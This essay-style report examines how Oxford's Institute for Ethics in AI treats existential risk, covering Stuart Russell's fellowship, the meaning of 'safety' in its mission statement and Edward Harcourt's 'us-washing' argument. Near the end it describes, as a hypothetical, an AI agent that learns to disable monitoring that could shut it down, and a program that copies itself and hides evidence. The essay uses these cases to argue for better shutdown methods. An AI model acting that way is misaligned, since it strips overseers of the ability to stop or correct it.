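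No transcript or report of the discussion seems to be public, so we don't know how the panel answered its question. The announcement is still some evidence of engagement, since the organisers treated loss of control as a subject for public debate. But their choice of panellists made it less likely that anyone would present the strongest case for worry. Seven months later, Ober and Tasioulas called that worry "seriously over-hyped".

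In June 2024, the institute took a paper to Athens for the Lyceum Project, a conference named after Aristotle's school. The paper presents a philosophy of AI that gives extinction a low priority. Its presentation at one of the institute's most prominent international events is the best evidence, among the institute's activities, of resistance to concern about existential risk. However, the conference was about Aristotle, and the objection to existential risk takes up about a page of the paper.

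Green returned to the topic in her conversation with McCord in September or October 2025. She described the existential threat as one of the leading narratives of the past, said that "it seems like we're moving away from that a bit", and asked McCord whether he agreed. He was less sure, which is why he brought up the red lines. She was giving her impression of public debate and didn't argue that the danger was small. That impression soon looked out of date, because within a year the UN's human rights chief was warning that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

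The other episodes of Green's podcast, *Accelerating AI Ethics*, suggest what she thinks people should hear about instead. Those listed in the University of Oxford's *ai ethics* catalogue include Shany on human rights and global accountability, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, on democracy.

### Russell's path from target to fellow

In 2022 Tasioulas chose Russell as the main example of what was wrong with the ethics of leading AI researchers. Russell spoke at the institute about his research on 27 February 2025, two weeks after Chang had said in the same seminar series that most AI designers misunderstand value. By October 2026 Russell was a senior fellow of the Accelerator programme.

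Russell gave his lecture seven months before Tasioulas resigned, so the change of director does not explain the invitation. Tasioulas had criticised preference utilitarianism but had never denied that Russell was worth arguing with, and he could invite him without withdrawing that criticism. The fellowship came later, under Edward Harcourt. The programme's web pages do not mention Russell up to about May 2026, so he probably joined that summer or autumn.

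The Accelerator Fellowship Programme's *Meet Our Fellows* mentions no project for him or for about half the other fellows. If he uses the fellowship to develop a way of verifying that AI agents will accept being switched off, the institute will be supporting work on the control problem for the first time in this programme. If he just gives a few talks, the institute will be doing what it already did in 2025.

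He is one of 15 fellows on the page. The others include Tang, Buolamwini, Nelson, Shany, Marietje Schaake and Isabelle Ferreras. Schaake, a former Dutch politician, writes about the power of technology companies, and Ferreras studies labour. Angela Oduor Lungati is turning data from Ushahidi, a Kenyan organisation that collects reports from the public during crises, into a shared resource. Kit Green, an artist, is using performance to explore AI in therapy and the care of old people. Lucy Hall works for Save the Children, and Alistair Stephenson works for an alliance of American domestic workers. Only Russell's entry mentions AI safety, in the name of the association he leads.

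Besides the one person who worries about catastrophe, at least two of the other 14 have written on related subjects. In March 2026 the institute published a post that Shany co-wrote on the constitution Anthropic uses to shape Claude's behaviour, a subject close to alignment. Nelson and Lazar have argued that safety needs a wider meaning, which implies that safety needs work. But Shany and Nelson came to the institute to study human rights and the practical use of ethical frameworks, and the programme has so far spent most of its money on such subjects.

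Within a few months, the institute appointed Russell, one of the best-known people who think advanced AI might escape human control, and hosted Thorstad, a philosopher who thinks the main argument for that conclusion fails. Emma Curran, a member of the institute's team, also works on risk and the far future. These choices suggest that the institute does not want to ignore existential risk. But Thorstad and Curran both criticize common arguments for giving it priority, and apart from Russell, the institute has nobody of similar standing who defends those arguments.

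Russell's fellowship also bears on the old worry about Schwarzman, whose foundation pays for the programme. The programme appointed a scientist who wants governments to regulate AI strictly and who talks about losing control of it, so if Schwarzman had a veto over such people, he evidently did not use it here. This is somewhat reassuring about appointments, but it doesn't show whether a critic of Blackstone would have been equally welcome.

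### What "safety" means in the mission statement

While Oxford was planning the institute, the institute's page on the faculty's website listed privacy, information security, rules for automated behaviour, algorithmic bias, transparency and "wider impacts", a phrase that could cover almost anything. In its 2026 mission statement, the institute is more specific and promises research on AI ethics "including issues of safety and governance".

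This is the closest thing to evidence that the institute has absorbed existential-risk thinking, but it is weak because the statement doesn't specify what "safety" means. The word can refer to preventing an AI system from escaping human control, but also to stopping a chatbot from encouraging a depressed teenager to harm himself, or making sure that a delivery robot doesn't knock people over.

In spring 2026 the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Key themes* listed democracy, human rights, governance, well-being, society and the environment. Its current page lists human rights, governance, health and care, the family, and the philosophical foundations of AI. Neither list includes safety, but that absence should not be given much weight. Democracy, one of the institute's two founding principles, is also missing from the current list, yet the institute still says that its independent advice meets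 a need in a democratic society.

### Harcourt on human responsibility

Harcourt has written about AI's dangers but does not seem to have said how likely he thinks a catastrophe is. His fullest recent statement is *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (Harcourt 2026). Ethics-washing means giving a product a meaningless stamp of ethical approval. Harcourt coins "us-washing" for the opposite mistake, blaming AI for faults that are really people's own. He writes that when AI is bad, "its badness is our badness".

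His example is a sign he once noticed on the back of a cash register at a railway station, which told staff to smile when they gave change. He thinks a smile given on instruction means little, and that a society that turned human warmth into a sales technique should not be surprised when it builds chatbots that ask how people are feeling. He blames customers as well as companies, because people had learned to treat one another as means of satisfying their desires long before AI, for instance when they wrote lonely-hearts advertisements with a checklist for the perfect partner.

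This is a good account of companion chatbots, and it also applies to some much larger dangers. If terrorists used AI to make a virus, or governments rushed to deploy untested weapons because they feared one another, people would plainly be at fault. Harcourt's idea would also be a useful corrective to company executives who talk about superintelligence as if it were an outside event rather than something people are building.

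It is less helpful for loss of control, because who is to blame for a danger is a separate question from how to prevent it. An AI agent that runs the power supply of a large port, for example, might be rewarded in training for preventing blackouts and learn to disable any monitoring program that could shut it down. Harcourt could rightly blame the engineers who chose the reward, the managers who skipped the tests and the customers who wanted cheap electricity without interruptions. But the port would still have a machine that nobody could stop, and even better people would need better ways to shut it down.

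Harcourt is also suspicious of comparisons between people and machines. In the Schwarzman Centre's *Unfinished Revolutions*, he writes that much of the excitement and anxiety about AI depends on supposed similarities between AI and ourselves. He thinks the term "artificial intelligence" itself contains the unstated assumption that humans and machines share a single characteristic. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *AI and humanity*, his research examines whether a machine can really apologise, commiserate or even tell somebody something, and whether people should share their world with AI systems as tools or as peers.

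These doubts count against the idea that an AGI would probably have moral status, so Harcourt may disagree with Ober and Tasioulas about that. They count much less against the fear of losing control, because a program that can find a flaw in a bank's security, copy itself to another computer and hide the evidence is dangerous whether or not it understands anything as a person does. If Harcourt is right that it would have no real patience, sympathy or remorse, that gives us little reason to worry less.
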